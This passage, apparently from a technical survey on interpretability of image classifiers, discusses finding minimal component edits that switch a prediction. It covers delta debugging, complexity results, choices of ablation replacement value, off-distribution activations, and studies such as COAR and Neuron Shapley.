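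With only two classes, any edit that blocks "cat" switches the prediction to "dog", so the result can prove that an edit is as small as possible. In the three-component classifier, E alone preserves "cat", and so does F alone, so any switching edit must include both. These two runs show that no edit with fewer than two components can work. With 1,000 classes, an edit that blocks "tabby cat" may produce a class other than the intended "collie", so the researcher would first have to define the test as "tabby scores higher than collie" and then check the top prediction separately.

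The argument fails without monotonicity. In the original toy classifier, B alone preserves "cat", because removing A and C leaves B's 0.6. Removing only A still switches the class, even though the reasoning above implies that every switching edit should include B.

To look for minimum circuits, Hadad and colleagues test small sets of components, starting with single ones, and record those whose removal breaks the behaviour as blocking sets. They then compute the smallest set that shares a component with each blocking set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this computed set, so if it is itself faithful, it is a minimum circuit. In experiments on small image classifiers, with blocking sets of up to three components, some of the computed sets were faithful. In some runs, the ordinary one-at-a-time search also found a circuit of the minimum possible size. The blocking-set method was the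 slowest of those compared. Binary search was the fastest but stopped at larger circuits, and the one-at-a-time search came in between.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging is a standard method for cutting a long input that crashes a program down to the part responsible. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to image classifiers. The method looks for a small set of filters, or of image patches in a vision transformer, that preserves the top prediction when the others are set to zero.

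The algorithm removes components in groups. It splits the current set in two and zeroes each half in turn. If the prediction stays the same, it discards that half and starts again with the remaining components. If it can't discard either half, it splits the set into smaller groups, down to single components.

Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with eight components, of which only 2 and 4 matter. Zeroing components 1 to 4 changes the prediction, but zeroing 5 to 8 does not, so the algorithm discards 5 to 8 together. It cannot discard either half of the remaining set, so it tries single components and discards 1, then eventually 3. The search ends when neither 2 nor 4 can be discarded. For M components, the number of tests grows roughly as M log M in favourable cases and as M² in the worst case.

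Khadka and colleagues call the final set 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single component from it changes the prediction. This is the same as locally minimal, and they state that the set need not be the smallest one.

For networks in which each filter contributes independently to the scores, they use a shortcut that tests every filter once. They say it gives the same guarantee, but it may not. Suppose three filters, tested in order, contribute +1.0, +1.0 and −1.1 to "cat minus dog". Removing the first would leave −0.1 and change the prediction to dog, so it stays. The second stays for the same reason. Removing the third raises the difference to 2.0, so it is removed. Either of the remaining two would now be enough alone, but the shortcut doesn't include the second pass needed to find this.

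Khadka and colleagues turned the sets into heatmaps and compared them with those from seven other methods, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. DD-CAM ranked first in 15 of 18 comparisons. For vision transformers, showing the network only the regions DD-CAM highlighted reduced its confidence by 8.3% on average, compared with 13.8% for the next best method. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the researchers measured how well the highlighted regions matched boxes drawn by radiologists, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. DD-CAM scored 0.263, and the next best method scored 0.181. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 2 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while the fastest methods took a few hundredths of a second.

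These scores measure the quality of the heatmaps, not how close the sets come to the minimum size. For transformers, Khadka and colleagues remove patches just before the last block and always keep the CLS token, which by then may have gathered much of the information the network needs. The set therefore shows which patches the last block still requires, and it can leave out patches that mattered only in earlier layers.

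Because DD-CAM looks for sets that preserve a prediction, it can also leave out backups. On the classifier with D, E and F, it would return either E or F, depending on the order of the tests, and the heatmap would not show that the other could also preserve the prediction. To find a switching edit, a researcher could replace all the components with their values from the source run, which gives the rival class, and then use delta debugging to restore as many as possible while keeping that class. On the same classifier, with zero as the replacement value, this would leave only E and F set to zero.

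### How hard is it to prove a minimum?

Checking that an edit switches the class takes one run of the network, but showing that no smaller edit does so can take vastly more computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how this difficulty grows with the size of the network, using multilayer perceptrons and counting individual neurons.

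One of their problems, which is close to the minimum edit by ablation, is to find at most u neurons whose removal changes a given network's output on a given input. Another, the patching version, is to find at most k neurons whose activations, when copied from a source run into a recipient run, make the recipient run produce the source's output. Both are NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one in reasonable time for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

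Adolfi and colleagues' *computational complexity* results show that the problems remain hard even for shallow networks or when looking only for small edits. Testing every set of k neurons among n takes roughly nᵏ runs, and their results make it unlikely that any method can avoid this kind of growth as k increases. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out efficient methods guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or as close to it in percentage terms as one likes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) had already shown that finding the smallest change to a network's input that alters its answer is NP-complete too, even with only a few layers.

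Another problem, which Adolfi and colleagues call circuit robustness, is to decide whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons we remove from a given list. Anyone who claims that a five-neuron ablation is the minimum has to solve this problem for k = 4. It is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the search itself, but it becomes manageable if the list of candidates is short.

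Quasi-minimal patching remains easy. An efficient algorithm can find a set of neurons that produces the source's output, along with one neuron in the set whose removal would stop it from doing so. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at this easier task. This would explain why the circuits they find often contain superfluous parts.

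These are all worst-case results, and a trained classifier could have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs are for multilayer perceptrons, which transformers contain, but don't directly cover a search over attention heads.

To prove that a six-cell edit is the smallest possible for one of Goyal and colleagues' pairs of bird images, a brute-force search would have to rule out about 436 trillion five-cell edits. At the speed of their greedy search, that would take over a thousand years.

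In small cases, a researcher can prove that an edit is minimal by testing every smaller one. A single-component edit like Joseph's needs no proof, and proving that a pair is minimal takes only one run per component. The twelve heads in the last layer of a Base-size transformer have 4,095 possible combinations at the CLS token, so a researcher could try them all. Across all 144 heads, with each head edited at every position, ruling out everything smaller than a four-head edit takes 497,784 runs, which is tedious but possible. If each of the 7,200 head-and-position pairs counts as a separate component, the triples alone would take about 62 billion runs.

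## How much depends on the value that replaces the original activation?

A minimum edit is a minimum only for a particular choice of replacement value. In the toy classifier, suppose component A has an activation of 2.5 on the cat photograph and the final layer multiplies it by 0.8, which gives A's contribution of 2.0. B and C together contribute −0.5, so if we change A's activation to a,

cat minus dog = 0.8 × a − 0.5

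and the class switches when a is below 0.625.

To compare the usual replacements, we also need A's activation on other images. Suppose three quarters of a dataset are cat images, where A's activation is 2.5, and the rest are dog images, where it is 0.5, so the average is 2.0. Suppose also that B and C contribute the same amounts on every image.

| Replacement for A | New activation | Cat minus dog | Prediction |
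|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | cat |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | dog |
| Dataset average | 2.0 | 1.1 | cat |
| Original plus random noise | varies | varies | depends on the noise |
| Value from a random image | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1.5 or −0.1 | cat in three draws out of four |
| Value from a chosen dog image | 0.5 | −0.1 | dog |
| Optimised constant | about 1.88 | about 1.0 | cat |

The minimum edit is one component with zero, but no edit switches the prediction with averages, because replacing B or C with its average changes nothing and replacing A is not enough. Goyal and colleagues' cell swaps guarantee that a switching edit exists. Zero and averages don't, because replacing every component with a constant makes the network give the same answer for every image, and that answer may be "cat".

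### Zero and the average

Setting A to zero tests whether the prediction stays the same when the component outputs nothing, but it also removes any part of the output that is the same for every image. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's warning about attention heads that mainly add a constant, such as 100, to the residual stream. Later layers may rely on that constant, so removing it can badly disrupt the model even if the head carries no information about the input. If A were 2.5 on every image, it could not help tell cats from dogs, but setting it to zero would still switch the class.

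Replacing A with its average tests only whether the prediction depends on the difference between A's activation on this photograph and that average. The result depends on which dataset is used to compute the average. Averaging over equal numbers of cats and dogs gives a replacement value of 1.5 and a logit difference of 0.7, while averaging over dogs alone gives a value of 0.5 and switches the class. In a transformer, a researcher also has to decide whether to compute a separate average for each position, since corner patches usually show background and centre patches usually show the animal.

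*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that zero ablation often gives noisy results. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found that fixing a unit of an image classifier at its average activation hurt performance more than fixing it at zero, so they used zero throughout. A likely reason is that their networks set negative activations to zero. A filter that responds only to airplanes then outputs zero on most photographs, and fixing it at its average would add a weak sign of an airplane to all of them.

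### Noise and random images

Adding random noise to A tests how precise its activation has to be. In the toy classifier, the noise switches the class in about 3% of runs when its standard deviation is 1 and in about 27% when it is 3. The result therefore means little unless the researcher justifies the size of the noise. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation over the training images. In one of Zhang and Nanda's language-model experiments, adding noise at three times the normal standard deviation to the vector for one crucial word cut the average probability of the correct answer from 0.481 to 0.129.

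Noise also leaves some of the original information in place. The noisy activation still centres on 2.5, and later layers may recover part of the signal, especially if the noise affects many components independently.

Replacing A's activation with its value from a random image tests whether the value has to come from this photograph. This counts as both patching and ablation, because the value comes from another run but carries no information about this photograph. Over many draws, the average logit difference is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 1.1, the same as for the dataset average, but a quarter of the draws switch the class. A researcher who drew only one image and got a dog would wrongly conclude that random replacement reliably switches the prediction.

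### A comparison in a vision transformer

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the replacement value matters in trained networks. They edited individual numbers, or neurons, in z, the attention output that Joseph replaced, in a Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches and in several language models. They tried replacing each neuron's value with zero, its average, and its most common value, which they call its peak. They also tried random replacements, which they obtained by running the vision transformer on random pixels and the language models on random or generated text.

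They selected half of the attention neurons at random, replaced all of their activations, and measured accuracy. They tested image models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and language models on 100,000 units of text, where accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts the next unit.

| Replacement | Vision transformer | Mistral 7B (language) | OPT 1.3B (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.32% | 60.05% | 55.05% |
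| Most common value | 47.72% | 51.30% | 44.54% |
| Average | 48.65% | 49.71% | 42.39% |
| Zero | 48.65% | 48.03% | 41.77% |
| Random input | 39.29% | 17.93% to 27.01% | 25.97% to 29.90% |

In the vision transformer, the three constants did about equally well, differing by less than the variation between random selections of neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the language model RoBERTa, where most attention neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero. For such neurons, zero, the average and the most common value are nearly the same number. Random pixels did more damage, but they are a harsher test than a random photograph because they are unlike anything in the training set.

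These results suggest that replacing an activation with zero or with its average would often give the same outcome for a head like Joseph's. But the results are averaged over many images, with thousands of neurons replaced at once, and a minority of neurons in RoBERTa are not centred on zero. The choice of replacement value could still change the outcome for a single head on a single photograph, as it does for A.

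### Choosing the constant by optimisation

Zero and the average are convenient guesses at a neutral value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a random input from the dataset, M(X) is the network's normal output, and M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. The loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages it over the dataset. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard loss that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They start with a at the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent.

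In the toy classifier, the unedited network gives "cat" a probability of 81.8% on the cats and 47.5% on the dogs, or 73.2% on average. Fixing A makes the output the same for every image, and the loss is lowest when the fixed probability equals this average. That requires a logit difference of about 1.0, and so an activation of about 1.88. If the loss were the squared error in the logit difference instead, the best constant would be exactly the average activation, 2.0. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant under squared error whenever the later computation is linear in the component, which is rarely true of a deep network.

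The argument for the method depends on distinguishing deletion, which removes information the network was using, from what Li and Janson call spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Under spoofing, the network either treats the input as a different one or receives conflicting signals and computes something it never computed in training.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If we delete the component's information, the network can at best give each class a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69, which doesn't switch the prediction. If we insert the component's value from the other input, the prediction switches because the network becomes certain of the wrong class, and the loss is infinite.

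Whether spoofing is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher copies an activation from a collie photograph to test whether it makes the network predict "Border collie", misleading the network is the purpose of the edit. But if the claim is that the network needed the head to recognise the tabby, a switch that happens because the edit added information about dogs is poor evidence.

Let a* be the constant with the lowest expected loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its expected loss is an average of theirs. When the activation is replaced with zero, an average or a value from a random input, Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss beyond that of a* to spoofing.

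In their experiments, this extra loss was large. They tested the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences where it had to work out which of two people received an object. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss caused by replacing the activation with zero, 17.7% of the loss with values from random prompts, and 33.0% of the loss with the average value. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with one based on replacement values from closely matched prompts. The ranking from optimal ablation agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zero.

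The replacement value also affected how well circuits performed. With 1,000 connections left intact and all others ablated, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower loss than the best under random replacement. A circuit can therefore look incomplete because of the values that replace the activations outside it.

Optimal ablation minimises damage over a dataset, but a minimum edit concerns one photograph, on which a different constant may do less damage. On the toy photograph, a constant of 2.5 would leave the prediction unchanged. The best constant for one component also depends on which others the researcher ablates, so a search has to find new constants for every candidate set. Li and Janson consider this impractical for two standard circuit-finding methods that score connections one at a time. They also acknowledge that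 some components may have no neutral value, and that an optimised constant may activate a normally unused mechanism, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason not to treat low loss as proof that a circuit is faithful. When optimal constants replaced the rest of the network, a hand-built language-model circuit of 26 heads stayed close to the full model where the model was right, but reproduced only 10.0% of its errors. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors with averages and 40.6% with activations from other prompts.

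Other recent work on language models shows how much a conclusion can depend on the replacement. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the circuits work when activations from altered prompts replace those in the rest of the network. When averages were used instead, circuits for one task scored 0.00 in two models, while a circuit for the same task in a third model still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits had a small advantage on the kind of input used to find them when the replacements came from other inputs, but not when the replacements were zeros or averages.

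### Activations that no image produces

In the toy dataset, A is always 2.5 or 0.5. Zero, 2.0 and 1.88 are therefore off-distribution, meaning that no ordinary image produces them. Training directly shapes only how later layers respond to activations that training images produce, so their response to other values may tell us little about how the network handles real photographs.

Copying activations from a real image does not fully avoid this, because the combination can be new even if each value occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, in which a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1. One image produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the first value from the first image into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre,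 so it lies outside the circle. They prove that some pair of inputs will cause this for almost any shape of natural activations, except a box aligned with the axes.

They also construct a small network in which an off-distribution edit gives the expected class for an unexpected reason. Four activations feed three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

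Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The network adds up the outputs and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is zero. With "dog" for the positive class and "cat" for the other, the results are:

| Image | Activations (h₁ to h₄) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | dog |
| Second dog | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | dog |
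| First cat | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat |
| Second cat | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat |
| First cat, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | dog |

The edit adds the difference between the average dog and the average cat. It switches the prediction, but only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural images. The edit seems a reasonable way to turn a cat into a dog, so a researcher who checked only the predicted class would wrongly think it showed how the network recognises dogs.

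Moving the edited activations to the nearest point between the two natural dog activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), removes the switch. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused the switch. But that point is also the average of the two dog activations, and the network classifies it as "cat". When the later computation is not linear, even an average of only dog activations can fail to represent a dog.

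Li and Janson argue that almost any internal edit produces off-distribution activations, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. They are concerned with whether the new value carries misleading information into the later computation. Grant and colleagues agree that some departures from natural activations are harmless, such as changes in directions that have no effect on later layers, but they regard any other departure as potentially misleading. They recommend that researchers report how far their edits move activations from natural ones and test the edits in different contexts.

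Distance alone is a poor warning sign, however. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models and confirmed that the pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then tested whether two common distance measures could identify the successful edits that depended on these pathways. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", both measures did worse than guessing in every model, and on a grammar task they did little better than guessing at best. A patched activation that looks natural may therefore still change the predicted class through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

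### Choosing the source image

Patching in this component's activation from a dog image tests whether the difference between that activation and the original one is enough to change the predicted class. The dog image should match the original image in everything except the animal, because otherwise the patch can also carry over differences in background, lighting, pose and size.

Suppose the indoor background contributes 0.8 of A's activation of 2.5 on the cat image, and the dog image with an activation of 0.5 shows a dog on a lawn. The same dog indoors would give an activation of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Patching in that value gives a logit difference of 0.54, and the prediction stays "cat". Patching from the original dog image therefore switched the prediction only because it changed both the animal and the background.

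Inputs are easier to match in text than in photographs. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same length but different correct answers, so every position in one had a counterpart in the other. Either prompt could serve as the source, although Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in the two directions tests different things. The nearest equivalent for photographs is to replace the cat with a dog of similar size and pose and leave every other pixel unchanged. If the edit is at a patch position, the dog's ears and face should also fall in the same patches as the cat's. This alignment matters less at the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole picture.

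Even a well-matched pair differs in more than the class label. A dog's muzzle, coat and ear shape differ from a cat's, and the patch may transfer any of these features. Li and Janson add that constructing matched inputs takes subjective judgement, and that the parts the inputs share can leave useful information about the original input in the activation. The shared background is kept deliberately in a cat-dog test, but a matched patch therefore does not measure the effect of removing all the component's information.

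Before patching, a researcher should check that the network confidently classifies the source image as the rival class. Another control is to replace the cat with a different tabby, using the same editing method. If patching from that image also switches the prediction to "Border collie", the cause may be an editing artefact or a fragile prediction.

The choice of source image is especially important because Joseph's photograph probably contained both a cat and a collie. Patching from a copy with the cat removed would test whether the head's evidence for the cat had kept "collie" from being the top prediction. If the copy had a second collie in place of the cat, the patch could also add evidence for a dog. Patching from an unrelated collie photograph would mix both effects with those of a different scene. Without the source image, we can't tell which of these tests Joseph's edit resembles.

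### What to report with a minimum

For another researcher to reproduce a claimed minimum, the report needs to state:

- the exact model and weights, the recipient image and how the program resized and cropped it
- the list of editable components, and whether each position counts separately
- the replacement rule, with enough detail to recompute the values: the images and positions behind an average, the size of the noise and the number of draws, the source image itself, or the loss and dataset behind an optimised constant
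- for edits to several components, whether all the values came from the same source image, and whether the researcher optimised any constants together
- the logits before and after the edit, including those of any third class that came close
- the search method, and which smaller edits the researcher ruled out using the same replacement rule

The replacement rule has to stay fixed during the search. If a researcher may pick any value for any component, setting B's contribution below −0.9 is enough to switch the toy classifier's prediction, as is setting C's below −2.6. Every component would then qualify as a minimum edit of size one. Repeating the final edit with a second replacement value takes only one more run. For A, it would have shown that replacing the activation with zero switches the prediction but replacing it with the average does not.

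## How few components are enough to change the predicted class?

The toy classifier had only three components, so the smallest edit was easy to find. Trained networks have hundreds or thousands, so proving that an edit is the smallest possible is rarely practical. Most researchers instead rank the components, edit the top few and record how often the predicted class changes.

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for every pair of classes in a small convolutional network. The network has 224 filters in three layers and correctly classifies 84.66% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer and dog. Their main product was a searchable catalogue of the network's components. Each component's entry, called a "Manifestation Unit", lists what the component responds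 to and how to edit it. They tested the catalogue by using it to choose which filters to edit.

### Eight filters out of 224

To change a prediction from truck to dog, for example, they looked up eight filters that respond to dogs, multiplied those filters' activations by 30, 50 or 70, and recomputed the later layers. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so testing each pair with all three multipliers took 270 trials. A trial succeeded if the target class became the top prediction and its probability rose by more than 0.1. The second condition excludes images that were already close to a tie.

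| Choice of the eight filters | Trials that switched to the target |
|---|---|
| Filters that respond to the target more than to any other class | 76.3% |
| Filters ranked by selectivity, without that rule | 58.9% |
| Random filters, average of three draws | 6.7% |

The rule in the top row matters because many filters respond to more than one class. One filter in the third layer has a selectivity score of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. Early in the project, amplifying such filters to change the prediction from "dog" to "cat" sometimes made "dog" more probable.

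The choice of filters clearly makes a large difference. But the 6.7% rate for random filters is compatible with many changed predictions, because a truck that became a frog instead of a dog counted as a failure. If amplifying random filters always switched the prediction to one of the nine other classes at random, it would hit the target only about 11% of the time.

Eight filters are only 3.6% of the network's total, but multiplying an activation by 30 to 70 is a drastic change. In the toy classifier, C contributes −1.1 to "cat minus dog", and multiplying it by 2.4 is enough to switch the class. With a multiplier of 30, any component that contributes more than about 0.05 towards "dog" could overturn cat's lead of 1.5.

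How unnatural the new values are depends on the original values. If a dog filter outputs 0.1 on a truck and 3 on a dog, multiplying its truck output by 30 would give its normal dog value, and multiplying by 70 would give more than twice that value. A filter that outputs zero on the truck stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

The success rate rose from 44% with a multiplier of 10 to 73.3% with 30 and 80.0% with 70. A rate of 80% leaves at most 18 of the 90 pairs unswitched, but Chouman and colleagues list 25 pairs that failed with every multiplier from 10 to 100. These inconsistent figures may come from different runs or source images. The researchers later switched 23 of the 25 pairs, mainly by using even larger multipliers or another photograph. The remaining two were airplane to automobile and ship to truck, and the researchers found that filters selective for airplanes also respond strongly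 to automobiles.

### Zeroing instead of amplifying

In a separate test, Chouman and colleagues zeroed the eight filters most closely associated with each image's class, using natural images that the network classified correctly. They report using 100 images per class in the text but 1,000 in a table. The lower figure is more plausible, since the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 images per class and the network misclassifies about 15% of them.

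Zeroing the selected filters lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while zeroing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. Zeroing the selected filters therefore changed the prediction on about 38% of the images. These changes could be to any other class, which is easier to achieve than a switch to a chosen class.

Deer had the smallest gap between the selected and the random filters, only 4.7 points. Chouman and colleagues connect this with the small number of filters selective for deer, 24 compared with 29 to 57 for the other classes. That explanation is not fully convincing, because eight filters are a third of the deer group, and removing them might be expected to do more harm. Perhaps the network recognises deer partly through filters that respond more strongly to other animals. Deer was also one of the easiest classes to produce by amplification, so the filters that can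 push an image into a class are not always the ones that keep it there.

The researchers chose to zero eight filters and did not establish that eight was the minimum. The gap between selected and random zeroing was 11.2 points with three filters and 25.3 with five, so smaller edits must have been enough on some images. The network is small enough to test every edit of up to three filters. With a fixed replacement value, this takes about 1.9 million runs per image, which is feasible with such small pictures.

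### A few filters carry much of a network's accuracy

Earlier researchers asked a broader question, namely how many filters a network can lose before it fails on images in general. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, and scored it by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

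Shapley value of filter i = average of [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

Here V is the network's accuracy with only the listed filters working. To compute the average, one puts all the filters in a random order, takes S to be the filters before i, and repeats this for many orders. The score therefore reflects what a filter adds to many combinations, including some where its backup is missing.

In the classifier with components D, E and F, D looks most important when we remove one component at a time, because E and F each compensate for the other's removal. If V is the "cat minus dog" difference, the Shapley values are 0.6 for D and 1.0 each for E and F, because E and F each add 1.9 when the other is absent. The two components with the highest Shapley values are therefore E and F, and removing them is the minimum edit that greedy search missed.

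An exact calculation requires testing every possible subset of filters. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders for removing filters, skipped the parts of each order where too few filters remained for the network to work, and used most of their runs on filters whose place in the top group was still uncertain.

Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Removing the top 20, about 0.1% of all filters, was enough to make correct predictions wrong on roughly two thirds of the test images. But these filters matter for images of all kinds, so removing them does little to explain why the network calls a particular photograph a cat and not a dog.

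Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, looked for neurons that matter to a single class. They weakened or cut each neuron's outgoing connections and called the neuron critical if this significantly lowered the class's score over many images. They then masked a growing share of the critical neurons in each layer of four ImageNet networks (ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-Tiny). Accuracy on the class, averaged over ten classes, dropped sharply before that share reached 20%, with the sharpest drops in smaller networks such as ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

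A small share of the critical neurons in every layer can still add up to a large number. Ahmad and colleagues also don't describe a comparison with random neurons for this test, so general damage to the network may explain part of the drop.

### Why the most selective units are often the wrong ones

Several studies found that removing the units that respond most selectively to a class, which would avoid the need for these searches, often does little harm. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) investigated why in four ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

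For each class, they sorted the units in a layer into 16 groups of equal size by selectivity (how much more a unit responds to the class than to other images) and average activation over all images. They then set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

Zeroing the group that was both highly selective and highly active caused the largest falls in class rank. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", a small bird, no group in any layer caused a fall of more than 60 places. Zeroing selective groups with weaker activations usually had little effect, although linear probes could identify the class from them well. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while other groups also mattered in the two newer networks.

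Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only a weak link between selectivity and damage because they ranked units by selectivity alone, and so averaged over units with strong and weak activations. The size of the edit may also explain part of the result. Setting an activation of 5 to zero changes it ten times as much as zeroing an activation of 0.5, so zeroing the most active units also changes the activations most.

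These results concern a sixteenth of a layer at a time, which is not a small set. An average fall in rank also does not show how many images had a different top prediction.

### Predicting an edit from random ones

Testing filters one at a time can miss backups, but testing them in pairs soon becomes expensive. A ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has about 258 million pairs. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, propose a method called COAR (component attribution via regression), which learns from random ablations of many components at once. For a single image, the steps are:

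1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the network and record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random choices.
4. Use linear regression to find the values of b and w that best fit the results:

predicted margin = b + the sum of w over all components still in place

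Each component's w estimates how much that component adds to the margin. The formula has no interaction terms, but it can still reflect some of the effects of interactions because other components are missing in every run. Suppose we apply it to D, E and F by removing two of the three at a time, with "cat minus dog" as the margin. The margin is 0.8 when only E or only F remains, and −0.5 when only D remains. The fit therefore scores E and F each 1.3 higher than D, whereas removing one component at a time ranks D highest.

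Shah and colleagues tested the formula on new random ablations of the same size and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual margins. They compared the formula's predictions with those made by adding up the effects of removing each component alone.

| Network and data | Components | Runs per image | COAR | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
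| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer (Base), ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 means that the sum explains about 42% of the variation in the margin, leaving more than half unexplained. The predictions also got worse for larger ablations. On ResNet-50, the correlation fell to 0.48 when the researchers removed 10% of the filters instead of the 5% used for fitting.

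Researchers can still use the scores to choose a small candidate set, adding components from the highest w down until their total w exceeds the original margin. They then have to run the network without those components to check whether the prediction changes, and prune the set as they would after a greedy search. To switch the prediction to a particular class, such as "Border collie", they should use the logit difference between the original class and that class in the regression instead of the margin.

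Shah and colleagues used a related procedure to correct mistakes. ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a ballpoint pen as "keyboard". They compared each filter's score on this photograph with its scores on a random sample of other images, and removed the filters that lowered the margin much more on the photograph than on the sample. Removing three filters, or 0.013% of the total, changed the prediction to "ballpoint pen". The scores came from a regression on runs with about 1,136 filters missing, so it was not obvious that they would work when only three were removed.

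In the same way, they corrected every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set, with a separate edit for each. The median edit lowered overall accuracy only from 75.36% to 75.18%. These predictions may be relatively easy to switch, because the correct class is often a close runner-up when a network makes a mistake. A small change in overall accuracy can also accompany large effects on particular images. For example, the ballpoint-pen edit lowered the margin on some photographs of crosswords by more than 5.

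They also targeted a whole class. Removing eight filters cut accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. This edit was much more selective than removing the top 20 filters of Inception-v3, which harmed the network's performance overall.

COAR's ablations differ slightly from the earlier ones because they set weights rather than activations to zero. In a ResNet, a normalisation step follows each convolution, so a filter with zero weights can still produce a nonzero constant.

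### Editing features and concepts

Filters and heads are parts of the network's design, but researchers can also divide an activation in other ways. Sparse autoencoders like those in Prisma rewrite an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, one per feature, with only a few features active on any one image:

activation ≈ constant + f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + …

Setting f₁ to zero subtracts f₁ × direction 1 from the vector. In a Base-size transformer, this can change all 768 numbers at one position. If this switched the predicted class, the edit would count as one feature or as up to 768 individual numbers. Chouman and colleagues suggest using such features in their catalogue because a label that names only a filter's main class is inadequate when the filter responds to several classes.

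In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) start with a list of words such as "forest" and "harbour", whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder come without names. They feed captions containing each word into CLIP's text encoder and average the results to get a direction for the concept. Linear maps connect CLIP's representations with those of the classifier under study. A concept's strength on an image is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the image's representation, and erasing the concept sets that strength to zero.

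They look for two kinds of subset-minimal sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all the other concepts on the list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction to any other class.

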